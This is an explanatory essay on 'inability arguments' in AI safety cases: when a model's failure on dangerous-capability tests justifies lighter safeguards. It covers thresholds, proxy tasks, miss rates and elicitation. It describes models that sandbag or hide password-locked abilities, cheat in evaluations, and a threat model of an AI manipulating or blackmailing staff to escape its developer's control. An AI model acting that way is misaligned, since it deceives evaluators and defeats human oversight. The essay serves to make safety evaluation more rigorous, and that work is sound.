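# Arguing from an AI system's current weakness to lighter safeguards

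## What the argument says and where it is used

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided. The results help them decide on safeguards, which are measures to prevent harm from a capable model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out misuse, monitoring, limiting who gets access, and securing the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model). When a model does badly on the tests, its developer may conclude that it is too weak to do serious harm and needs fewer safeguards. That conclusion rests on an incapability claim, which is a claim that a system could not cause a stated harm even if it or its user tried. Researchers call an argument built on such a claim an "inability argument".

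Written out, the reasoning runs:

1. Causing harm H requires ability A.
2. The model failed tests of A.
3. So the model lacks A.
4. So safeguards against H can be lighter.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests a small test that bears on whether an AI system could survive on the internet without its developer and earn money until it had substantial resources of its own. The test is whether the system, working alone in a web browser, can open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. If it cannot, the argument goes, it is unlikely to be able to support itself, so its developer needs only light safeguards against that possibility.

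The argument can go wrong at several steps. "Causing H requires A" is false if some other route leads to H (the system might steal money instead of earning it). "The model lacks A" does not follow from "The model failed", because a model can fail a test that it has the ability to pass. The testers may not have drawn the ability out, which is called underelicitation, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Finally, the argument justifies lighter safeguards only against H. A model too weak at biology to help with a weapon may still be very good at breaking into networks.

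### Cannot, did not, will not

People discussing test results often do not distinguish between the claims that the model did not do something in the tests, that it cannot do it, and that it will not do it.

Saying that a model "did not" do a task describes a finite number of attempts, made with particular prompts and tools and a particular amount of computing. Saying that it "cannot" do the task is a claim about every attempt that anyone could realistically make, including attempts by users with better tools than the testers had and months to spend. Saying that it "will not" do the task is a prediction about its behaviour, which can be true even if the model is fully able to do it.

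A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do. Suppose a model answers none of a set of virology questions because it was trained to refuse them. Its score of zero is evidence only that it will not answer. A little further training could remove the refusals, and the model might then answer most of the questions correctly.

A developer needs a good deal of extra argument to conclude that a model cannot do a task because it did not do it in testing. One clear success shows that a model has an ability, but no single failure shows that the ability is absent. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for more than a low score. The model should still fail after the developer has trained it on examples of people doing the task, and the developer should have grounds for thinking that such training brings the ability out. The developer must also argue that its red team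 (the people it assigns to attack the system) is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the users, or the system itself, would be. And the model must remain incapable for as long as it is in use.

### Safety cases and the four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues were describing one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies once had to show only that a design followed the rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), critics objected after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s that following rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole, and safety cases emerged as an alternative. In a safety case, the company has to argue that it has achieved an outcome,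 and reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them.

On their account, a safety case has four parts: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which all of this holds. One objective might be to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adopts the definition in the Ministry of Defence standard, which also limits a case to "a given application in a given environment". Scope matters a lot for incapability claims, because a claim that holds for a chatbot without tools may fail for the same model with a browser and a bank account.

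Safety cases also have critics, who think they give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. For AI, they are still partly an ambition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says the company is building towards them and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

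In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that an AI safety case might contain into four kinds, which they explained with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the diamond is safe without protection. In a control argument, the robber could take the diamond if he were free, but he is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber has the skill and the opportunity, and the owner relies on his firm commitment to obeying the law. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security service and takes its manager's word that the diamond is safe. The manager's counterpart is an AI adviser, at least as credible as human experts, that judges whether another system is dangerous.

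Inability and control arguments both conclude that the system cannot do the harm, but they have opposite implications for safeguards. In a control argument, the model fails to cause harm only because safeguards such as filters and monitors stop it, which is a reason to keep them. An inability argument, in Clymer and colleagues' sense, can justify removing safeguards because it has to hold even if the developer publishes the weights and removes every restriction. A developer who tests a model with its safeguards switched on and then cites the result as grounds for dropping them has confused the two arguments.

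### Thresholds, and what "lighter" means

By the time this sorting appeared, the inference was already part of company policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the policy as pairing levels of capability with the protections each would require, and as committing Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Frameworks of this type later served as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union.

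These policies are based on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer's policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help with a chemical or biological weapon to people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced, allowed a model to stay at the baseline standard of protection, called ASL-2 (for "AI Safety Level"), if testing showed that it was far enough below every threshold. If the company could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold and move up to ASL-3. An inconclusive test therefore led to more protection, which is the right default because it is easy to be wrong about whether a model is below a threshold.

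OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* takes a similar approach. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Its model Astra was the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

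A model that stays below the thresholds does not need the heavier filters. Anthropic's ASL-2 included training against harmful answers, automated detection of misuse, and rewards for people who found universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat all of a model's refusals. For models above the weapons threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds classifier guards, separate programs that screen for dangerous content. The company then has to decide which trusted users to exempt from the guards. If a model needs no guards, its developer can skip that decision and offer everyone the same version.

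Protection of the weights varies in the same way. Under version 2.2, Anthropic designed ASL-2 security to stop most opportunistic attackers and ASL-3 security to withstand thieves less capable than nation states. It expected ASL-4 security to withstand nation states too. The highest level takes much more work than the lowest, so a finding that a model is weak can save a company a lot of effort.

Outsiders see less of how a developer monitors its own use of its models. A company that is sure its model could not sabotage its research has little reason to check the model's everyday work. OpenAI no longer takes that view of its systems. After a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, it tightened its safeguards and now monitors every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

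Open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, gives up nearly all of these protections. It is also irreversible, because the developer cannot withdraw the copies. Strangers can train the model on data that brings out new abilities, and the developer cannot watch them do it. An incapability claim in support of open release therefore has to cover the versions other people may later make, as well as the model the developer tested.

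### Why developers use it, and when it holds

The argument's main attraction is that it doesn't require proof of good intentions. A trustworthiness argument has to show that a system which behaved well in testing will continue to do so in situations the testers never tried, including very rare ones. It also has to address the possibility that the system is behaving well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought the available trustworthiness arguments would probably need fundamental research advances. An incapability claim avoids this problem by assuming that both the user and the system are trying to cause harm, and arguing that they would fail.

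The argument is sometimes correct, because a system that truly lacks an ability needs no guard against its use. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that was unlikely to cause a catastrophe whoever used it. Elaborate protection for such a model would be wasted. Anthropic defended its tiered standards in 2025 on this ground, saying that proportionate safeguards let a company concentrate its strictest measures on the models that pose the most risk. But Clymer and colleagues note that even with GPT-2, it is hard to rule out that later improvements in the software around the model would make it dangerous. They therefore ask developers to show a margin of safety, meaning a wide gap between what the model can do and what causing the harm would require.

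They rated tests of dangerous capabilities as strong evidence that developers could gather without new research, but as a method that scales badly. They reasoned that a system able to do half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too, such as supporting itself online. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* adds that when a model is far below a threshold, it matters little if the test or the threshold is slightly wrong. As scores approach the threshold, such errors can change the conclusion, and confidence in the argument should fall.

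For some time developers relied on the argument without stating it. Buhl and colleagues observed in 2024 that system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models, arguably already contained inability arguments. The AI Security Institute said more generally that the argument is implicit whenever someone uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify safety.

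When an argument is left unstated, nobody has to defend its premises. A company can report that its model stayed below every threshold in its own policy without giving any reason to think the thresholds are set at the right level. Buhl and colleagues hold that a real safety case must give that reason. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an example of an explicit argument about cyberattacks.

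Several people who set out the argument expected it to fail as models improved. Clymer and colleagues thought developers would rely first on inability, then control, then trustworthiness. Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". By November 2025, Bowman (2025) was describing models in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. He found the division into capability, alignment and control inadequate for these models.

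Developers still use incapability claims, though how much these claims can justify is now disputed. In the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic recommends that a company whose AI systems could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences make a strong argument that they will not, and allows that this argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". Other kinds of argument also include claims of inability. For example, a developer who relies on a filter to prevent misuse is claiming that users cannot get around the filter, and has to test that claim in much the same way as a claim about what an AI system cannot do.

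## Turning a feared harm into a claim that can be tested

Nobody can directly test whether a model poses an unacceptable cyber risk. The claim is too vague, and the closest thing to a direct test would be letting people attack real targets with the model's help. A developer has to narrow the claim until it can be tested, then argue that the narrow claim supports the broad one. The cyber template that Goemans and colleagues published in November 2024 shows how to do this step by step.

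The argument uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something like a test result or an expert's opinion. An argument explains how evidence supports a claim, or how several smaller claims add up to a larger one. At each step, the developer writes down the assumption it depends on and any defeaters, which are specific reasons that would invalidate the step if true. Much of the evidence has to come from tests because developers discover what an AI system can do after training it rather than specifying it beforehand, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

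One branch of the template concerns an amateur with some technical background who uses the model to attack infrastructure. From top to bottom, it runs roughly like this:

1. The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It poses no such risk through attacks of known types.
3. It cannot make a technical non-expert as good as a junior professional at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
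4. It cannot do this on a set of safe exercises in finding flaws, or on another set in exploiting them.
5. In a particular test, it scored no higher on those exercises than a junior professional would.
6. The evidence is the test record and an independent review of it.

Reviewers can use the record to settle the claim about the score. Every claim above it needs further assumptions, some of which are much more likely to hold than others.

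### Choosing which attackers to consider

Goemans and colleagues separate known types of attack from novel ones. Experts can list the known types and test for them, but nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. Their argument therefore relies on the developer to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case when one turns up, and take the system offline in an emergency, which is impossible after an open release. So only part of the top claim rests on the model's weakness, and the rest depends on the developer reacting in time. Goemans and colleagues warn that the developer might not, because the harm could happen before anyone notices it and because companies have strong incentives to keep a product running.

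For the known types, the developer draws up risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method of harm and a target. In the example, the method is finding and exploiting software flaws, and the target is infrastructure such as energy, water or telecommunications. The template has seven levels of attacker, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. The second level is the technical non-expert, who might be a data analyst or engineer with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The third is the cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience. The AI model gives "uplift" if it lets an attacker perform at a higher level.

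There are far too many combinations of attacker, method and target to test them all. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least those that need the least sophisticated abilities. They argue that a system that cannot help with these is unlikely to be a serious worry with the others.

This is a good inference when the harder task contains the easier one. A model that cannot locate a known flaw from a description of it is very unlikely to find a subtle new one by itself. Some evidence also suggests that models rank similarly at different levels of difficulty. In 2026, the AI Security Institute compared models on 70 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. At every level, GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier.

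The inference is weaker when the attacker changes as well as the task, because a skilled attacker needs less from the model. Someone with ten years of experience might save weeks by giving the tedious parts of an attack to a model that could never guide a beginner through the whole attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much AI increases the expected damage in nine attack scenarios, and found no consistent tendency for it to help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. The estimates are rough. Human experts supplied them for one scenario, the team largely used language models in place of experts for the others, and it advises against using the exact figures for decisions. Still, if AI does not reliably help beginners first, a developer cannot count on seeing beginners benefit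 before more skilled attackers do. It would be safer to ask, for each type of attacker, what is the easiest contribution a model could make that would be dangerous, given what that attacker can already do.

The ladder also leaves out harm from volume. Suppose a model lets an apprentice attack ten times as many targets with the same skill as before. The apprentice has not moved up a rung, so by the template's definition there is no uplift, even though the damage may be ten times as great. Murray and colleagues count the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage separately, and in their models AI raised risk through all four. Goemans and colleagues list volume as a topic for later research.

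A developer may also not know which attack is easiest, because governments keep some methods secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities to reduce this problem.

### When an exercise can stand in for an attack

Testers cannot attack real infrastructure, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable stand-ins for the dangerous task. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. These are easy to mark, because the player either retrieves the string or does not, and testers can make them as hard as they like.

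Most importantly, a proxy used to support an incapability claim must be one that anyone able to do the real task would pass. A model that passes might still be unable to carry out a real attack, but this error matters less because it only leads the developer to take more care than necessary. The dangerous error is to use a proxy that a capable attacker would fail. The proxy should therefore be no harder than the real task and require nothing that the real task does not.

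In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described tests of an Anthropic model on simulated networks without active defenders, where the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Success there did not establish that the model could beat a well-defended system. Failure would have been more informative, because a real target would usually be harder.

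But one of the failures was weak evidence of what the model could not do. The institute had built a range called "Cooling Tower" to simulate an attack on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it, but it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of the exercise, so the institute did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. An attacker who already had a way past those sections would not have the same difficulty. The same model finished a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in three of its ten attempts. A developer that looked only at whether the model finished Cooling Tower might have wrongly announced that it could not attack infrastructure.

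An average score can also mislead, because a model that scores low overall may be excellent at the one skill an attacker lacks. A company in a hurry to release its model also has a motive to pick exercises that the model does badly on, which is why Goemans and colleagues want outsiders to check the selection. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) warns that a model may score well by recalling material from its training. That is less of a problem for this argument than for most uses of tests, because it would make the model look stronger than it is and so lead to more caution, not less.

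Experts can judge whether a proxy is close enough to the real task, and experiments can help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how similar tasks are to one another, then checking that proxy scores predict performance on safe tasks similar to the dangerous one before relying on the proxy. Its example of a passing standard is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results it was not fitted to. That seems low for a safety argument, because a proxy that barely passed would leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, and some of that could come from people who did badly on the proxy but well on the real task.

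### Who sets the pass mark

The word "threshold" covers two decisions that different people should make. The first is how much risk society should accept, which depends on values and on the system's benefits. Goemans and colleagues assume that somebody outside the safety case has already decided this. They keep the accepted level of risk qualitative because they do not think anyone can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical level. The AI Security Institute also did not set this level when it presented the template, and pointed to a 2024 statement from Seoul in which governments agreed to develop thresholds together. Meanwhile, companies have mostly set their own, in policies like Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

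The other decision is what score on the exercises corresponds to an apprentice's level. This is a factual question, best answered by having non-experts and apprentices attempt the exercises using only internet search. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* treats it as a minimum requirement that people can easily see how a test's difficulty relates to the threshold.

Such studies can go wrong because participants may not try as hard as real attackers would. If the apprentices who set the baseline don't try hard, the pass mark comes out too low and the developer takes precautions early. If the non-experts working with the model don't try hard, the model looks less helpful than it is, and the developer may drop precautions that are still needed.

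In the template's example, the system scores no higher than an apprentice. A developer could plausibly have made this claim about leading models in 2023, when they succeeded on under 9% of apprentice-level tasks, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By 2025 they succeeded on around 50%. In April 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The example no longer fits leading models, but the method still applies to weaker models and to other harms.

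### Giving a reason to trust the test

The last step is to choose how to run the exercises and explain why the result should be trusted. Goemans and colleagues describe three set-ups. In a fully automated test, the model works alone. In the second, a person may give it hints or adjust its tools. In the third, a human uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how well the two groups do. A developer may need more than one of these, because an amateur chatting with the model might make no progress while someone who can build an agent from it, with tools and repeated attempts, gets much further.

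How hard the testers have to try depends on which attacker the claim is about. Modest effort is enough for a claim about a non-expert with $1,000, because the testers only have to try about as hard as that person could. For a claim about a state, they have to use the best known methods, and even then they may underestimate what the state could do, because it may have private data on software flaws that improves the model further.

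The developer should also have someone independent review the transcripts, and should argue that neither underelicitation nor sandbagging explains the failure.

Every one of these steps has to hold, so small doubts add up. If an argument has seven independent steps and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only about 70%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the developer would need to be about 99.3% sure of each step. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried to quantify the template's defeaters by asking 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to act as experts. Their average estimates for seven of the eight defeaters fell between 62% and 73%. Guesses from a small model deserve little weight, and the paper expected developers to deal with most of these problems in a real case. The exercise at least suggests which steps a filled-in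 version of the template would have to strengthen.

### Manipulation, where the test needs people

A computer can mark cyber exercises, which is a great advantage in testing. There are no equivalent exercises for manipulation, because an attempt succeeds only if a person changes their mind or does something they would not otherwise have done.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the safety case approach to this problem. The paper considers an AI system that works inside the company that built it and pursues its own goals. The system might blackmail an employee, or gradually persuade a team that its safety checks are slowing down important work. The feared harm is that the system escapes the company's control by manipulating its staff.

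They distinguish two ways to argue that a system could not do this. In a direct inability argument, testers have the system attempt manipulation in realistic settings, and it fails. In an indirect inability argument, testers show that the system lacks some skill that manipulation requires.

For the direct argument, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a standard of 99% confidence that the system succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. This is very demanding when every attempt needs a person, because testers would have to see the system fail about 4,600 independent attempts in a row on each task. A system that succeeded once in a thousand tries on average would have about a 1% chance of doing that.

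For comparison, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people for nine studies of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. Even if all of them had talked to the model, there would have been enough participants for only two tasks at the suggested standard, and about a third were in a control group that only read information cards. The others chatted with the model about public policy, investments or health supplements while it pushed a hidden goal. The researchers then checked whether participants had changed their views and whether they would take actions such as signing a petition or investing some of their bonus.

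The results varied widely with the setting. On policy and finance, the model beat the cards on three of four measures. On health it did less well, and it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing beliefs when the researchers gave it a goal without telling it to use manipulative tactics. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. So if a model fails to manipulate British users about their health, a developer has learned little about whether it could manipulate Indian investors, and perhaps less about whether it could manipulate engineers at an AI company.

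Akbulut and colleagues found that counting the manipulative tactics in the model's messages, though much cheaper than a study with people, doesn't work well as a replacement for one. Such tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was not, but their frequency did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. Simulated users are no easy substitute either, since conversations with them produced more of these tactics than conversations with real people did. Even a study with real people is a proxy for real harm, which the researchers could not ethically cause, so they invented the investment funds and the supplements.

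These difficulties make the indirect argument tempting. Dassanayake and colleagues name three skills that a system may need to manipulate people: situational awareness (understanding what it is and where it is running), strategic planning, and theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want). Testers can measure all three without recruiting anyone to be manipulated. Google DeepMind used the same kind of argument to claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth or situational awareness it would need to scheme, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) explains.

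An indirect argument can work if the system lacks just one skill, but only if manipulation requires that skill, which is hard to establish. Dassanayake and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a very good theory of mind and poor planning might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. A system that came across an embarrassing secret might not need a deep understanding of people to make a threat. Because the indirect argument also assumes that the list of skills covers every route to manipulation, Dassanayake and colleagues consider it generally weaker than direct testing and recommend it as a supplement.

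### How much a failed test proves

Suppose the developer has done all of this and the model has failed the test. How confident the developer should be that the model lacks the ability depends on how likely the model was to have it beforehand and on the test's miss rate, which is the chance that a capable model would fail.

In an example with invented numbers, 30 of 100 models like the one in question are capable, and the test misses 10% of capable models. Three capable models therefore fail, as do all 70 models that lack the ability. A model that fails still has a 3 in 73 chance of being capable, or about 4%.

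If *p* is the chance, before the test, that the model is capable, and *m* is the miss rate (the chance that a capable model fails), then Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is capable after it fails as *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*). This assumes that an incapable model never passes by luck.

| Chance the model is capable, before the test | Miss rate | Chance it is capable, after failing |
|---|---|---|
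| 30% | 10% | about 4% |
| 30% | 50% | about 18% |
| 70% | 10% | about 19% |
| 70% | 50% | about 54% |

If a model fails a test with a miss rate of 50%, the remaining risk that it is capable is more than four times as high as with a miss rate of 10%. The third row of the table matters more for the future. The test is as accurate as in the first row and the model has failed it again, but the remaining risk is 19% because the model was more likely to be capable before the test. To bring the risk back down to 4%, the developer would need a test that misses fewer than 2% of capable models.

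The starting probability rises as models improve. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate in November 2025 had been eight months, and two models it tested later were well ahead of both trends. A developer should therefore be more suspicious of a new model before testing it than it was of the last one, and the same result on the same test should leave it less reassured.

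More testing helps only if the new tests could catch what the old ones missed, so running one exercise a thousand times with the same poor tools is a waste of effort. If there is a 70% chance that a model is capable, and it fails a test that misses 10% of capable models, the chance falls to about 19%. Failing a second, independent test with the same miss rate lowers it to about 2%. But if both tests would miss a capable model for the same reason, the second failure adds nothing and the chance stays at 19%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* makes the similar point that evidence in general adds most when it is surprising given the evidence already available.

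Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how little many weak tests can show. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, and the model gives none in 520. A developer who initially thought the higher rate 30% likely should now think it about 25% likely. On Kaur's figures, roughly 4,400 such prompts would provide as much evidence as a single attempt by a method that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

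All of this may suggest more precision than anyone has. Developers rarely know their miss rates, and reasonable people will disagree about the starting probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites a survey of 19 people who work with safety cases, in which 13 took a negative view of quantitative methods and one took a positive view. But the direction of the effect does not depend on exact figures. A developer can lower its miss rate, which underelicitation and sandbagging both raise, but it has little control over the starting probability, because that comes from progress across the whole field.

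## Drawing out the model's full ability before concluding that it lacks one

A developer lowers its miss rate mainly through elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. In a small example reported in May 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 six hacking exercises that AISI expected would each take a human expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, the model succeeded every time on five of the exercises but not on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model succeeded every time on the sixth too.

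One success is enough to prove that a model has an ability, but a failure rules out only the set-up that was tested. To prove that the model lacks the ability, testers would have to rule out every prompt, tool and budget that a user might later try, and there are far too many to search. Even a limit that seems hard can sometimes be overcome. A model that accepts only text cannot inspect a photograph by itself, but somebody can connect it to a program that describes photographs.

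Testers can get closer to the upper limit of a model's ability by giving themselves advantages that users will not have, such as a version of the model that never refuses or more computing power than users could afford. If the model still fails, users without those advantages will probably fail too. The strength of a claim that the model lacks an ability depends a lot on how large the advantages were.

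### What testers can change, and what it costs

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. A model may fail because it misread the instructions or gave its answer in a format that the marking program did not accept, and a clearer prompt can fix both. A prompt can also ask the model to plan, or to break the task into parts. Improving a prompt mainly takes staff time, and testers have to do it again for each new model, because a prompt that works well for one may work badly for another.

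Tools and scaffolding take more work because engineers have to build and debug them. Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. With a command line, a model can attack a practice network instead of only describing an attack, and it can run its own code to see whether it works. Adding these things shows whether the model was failing because it lacked the means rather than the skill. They also create new ways to cheat, such as looking up the answer online. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers may cut off the model's internet access in response, but then they are testing it without something that real users will have.

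Repeated attempts can reveal an ability that a model shows only some of the time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared using a fixed amount of computing for one long attempt with splitting it among ten shorter ones, where one success was enough. Splitting raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the rate rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with the ten short attempts.

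Extra attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which of them worked. An attacker knows when an exploit has broken into a computer, but somebody with ten conflicting answers to a question about a toxin may have no way of knowing which is right. A test that a model passes if any of ten tries succeeds is therefore a better measure of the real danger in hacking than in biology.

Testers can also let an attempt run for longer by raising its token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write), or have the model reason for longer before it answers. Both methods cost money but take almost no skill.

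None of these changes gives a fair measure of a model that refuses to answer. Developers can instead test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse. Outside testers have to get this version from the developer or look for jailbreaks, which may weaken the model's answers or work only part of the time. Whoever holds a helpful-only version has to guard it carefully, since it will answer anyone who gets access.

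Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the task, is the most thorough method. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter et al. (2025) tested it on models with deliberately hidden abilities, including some that performed well only when the prompt contained a password. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability, but steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) did not. For one type of model, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability on a coding task. Combining techniques also seemed to help. Hofstätter et al. recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

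Fine-tuning requires suitable examples, computing power, and either the weights or a service that trains the model for the tester. It also makes success harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. For an open release this distinction hardly matters, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same training. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". If people can use a model only through the developer's website, the developer could reasonably give less weight to a success that took a lot of new training.

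Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies had reported about tests of one leading model each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described several elicitation methods. Anthropic and OpenAI reported testing helpful-only versions, and Google DeepMind reported making 10 to 50 attempts per cyber task. OpenAI did not specify which tests used which kinds of extra training, scaffolding or prompting. The other five companies, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, mentioned no elicitation methods. They may have used some without saying so, but an outsider who sees a low score from one of them cannot tell how hard the testers tried to raise it.

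### How hard to try

Testers should try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the most capable user would after release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires something similar of the companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, testers must use state-of-the-art methods that match both the abilities of the people who might misuse the model and how the company expects people to use it.

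The most capable user depends on who will have access. For an open release, it could be a state. If the claim is that a model could not sabotage its own developer, the right comparison is the developer's best internal set-up, because the model would be able to use it.

Tests with few attempts can easily underestimate even a weak attacker. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of an attempt with a budget of 50 million tokens at around $10. The non-expert in Goemans and colleagues' template, who has $1,000 to spend, could therefore afford about a hundred attempts. In its April 2026 results for harder exercises, the Institute averaged five attempts per model with the same token budget. Five is plenty for comparing models across dozens of exercises, but the non-expert could make twenty times as many attempts on a single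 target.

Testers may not be able to meet the standard in full. A test team has weeks, while a much larger number of users have months. Users also benefit from tools that appear after the tests, which is partly a question of when the claim should expire. Testers have to make up for some of this with advantages that users lack.

### The AI Security Institute's protocol

Elicitation is partly a craft, and a team that does it well with one model may not be able to explain why, or repeat its success with the next. In July 2025, AISI published a checklist meant to make the work more systematic. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty. A careless test could therefore make a model look like one trained with far less compute.

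Under the checklist, testers should treat elicitation as an experiment. They choose a baseline, decide in advance on the type of analysis, and run a small pilot. They use separate data for improving the set-up and for the final score. They then look for and fix gross failures, make sure the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They record both what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts.

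AISI also uses elicitation to model different attackers. Attackers differ in how well they can build scaffolding, how much computing they can pay for, and how well they know the subject, which affects the prompts they write and how well they can judge the answers. A tester can imitate each kind of attacker by restricting the set-up to match. A developer can then limit its incapability claim to amateur attackers.

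A year later, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the British, American and Japanese governments and the European Union, adopted part of the protocol. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends dividing the test items into three sets. Testers experiment freely on two to five items, adjust their prompts and settings on another 70% to 80%, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only once, for the score they report. The network calls failure to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

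The split keeps testers from inflating the score by adjusting a prompt until it happens to suit the questions they are marking. A claim that a model lacks an ability is more at risk from a score that is too low. An attacker with one target will adjust prompts to that target for as long as it takes, and does not care whether they work elsewhere. A developer making such a claim should therefore report any success during tuning as well as the final score. If the model solved a dangerous task once during tuning, it can solve that task, whatever it scored on the other 22 items.

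The network also warns about faults unrelated to the model's ability. A hosting company may run a compressed copy of the model, or allow it to read less text at once than the original can. Testers can catch some of these faults by checking that their early results roughly match published ones. They should also read transcripts of failed attempts, which may show that the model misunderstood the task, made a formatting error or quietly refused part of it. The network wrote its guidance for tests that a computer can mark and left out much of what is specific to agents, such as scaffolding design. It says that its practices apply to many agent tests as well.

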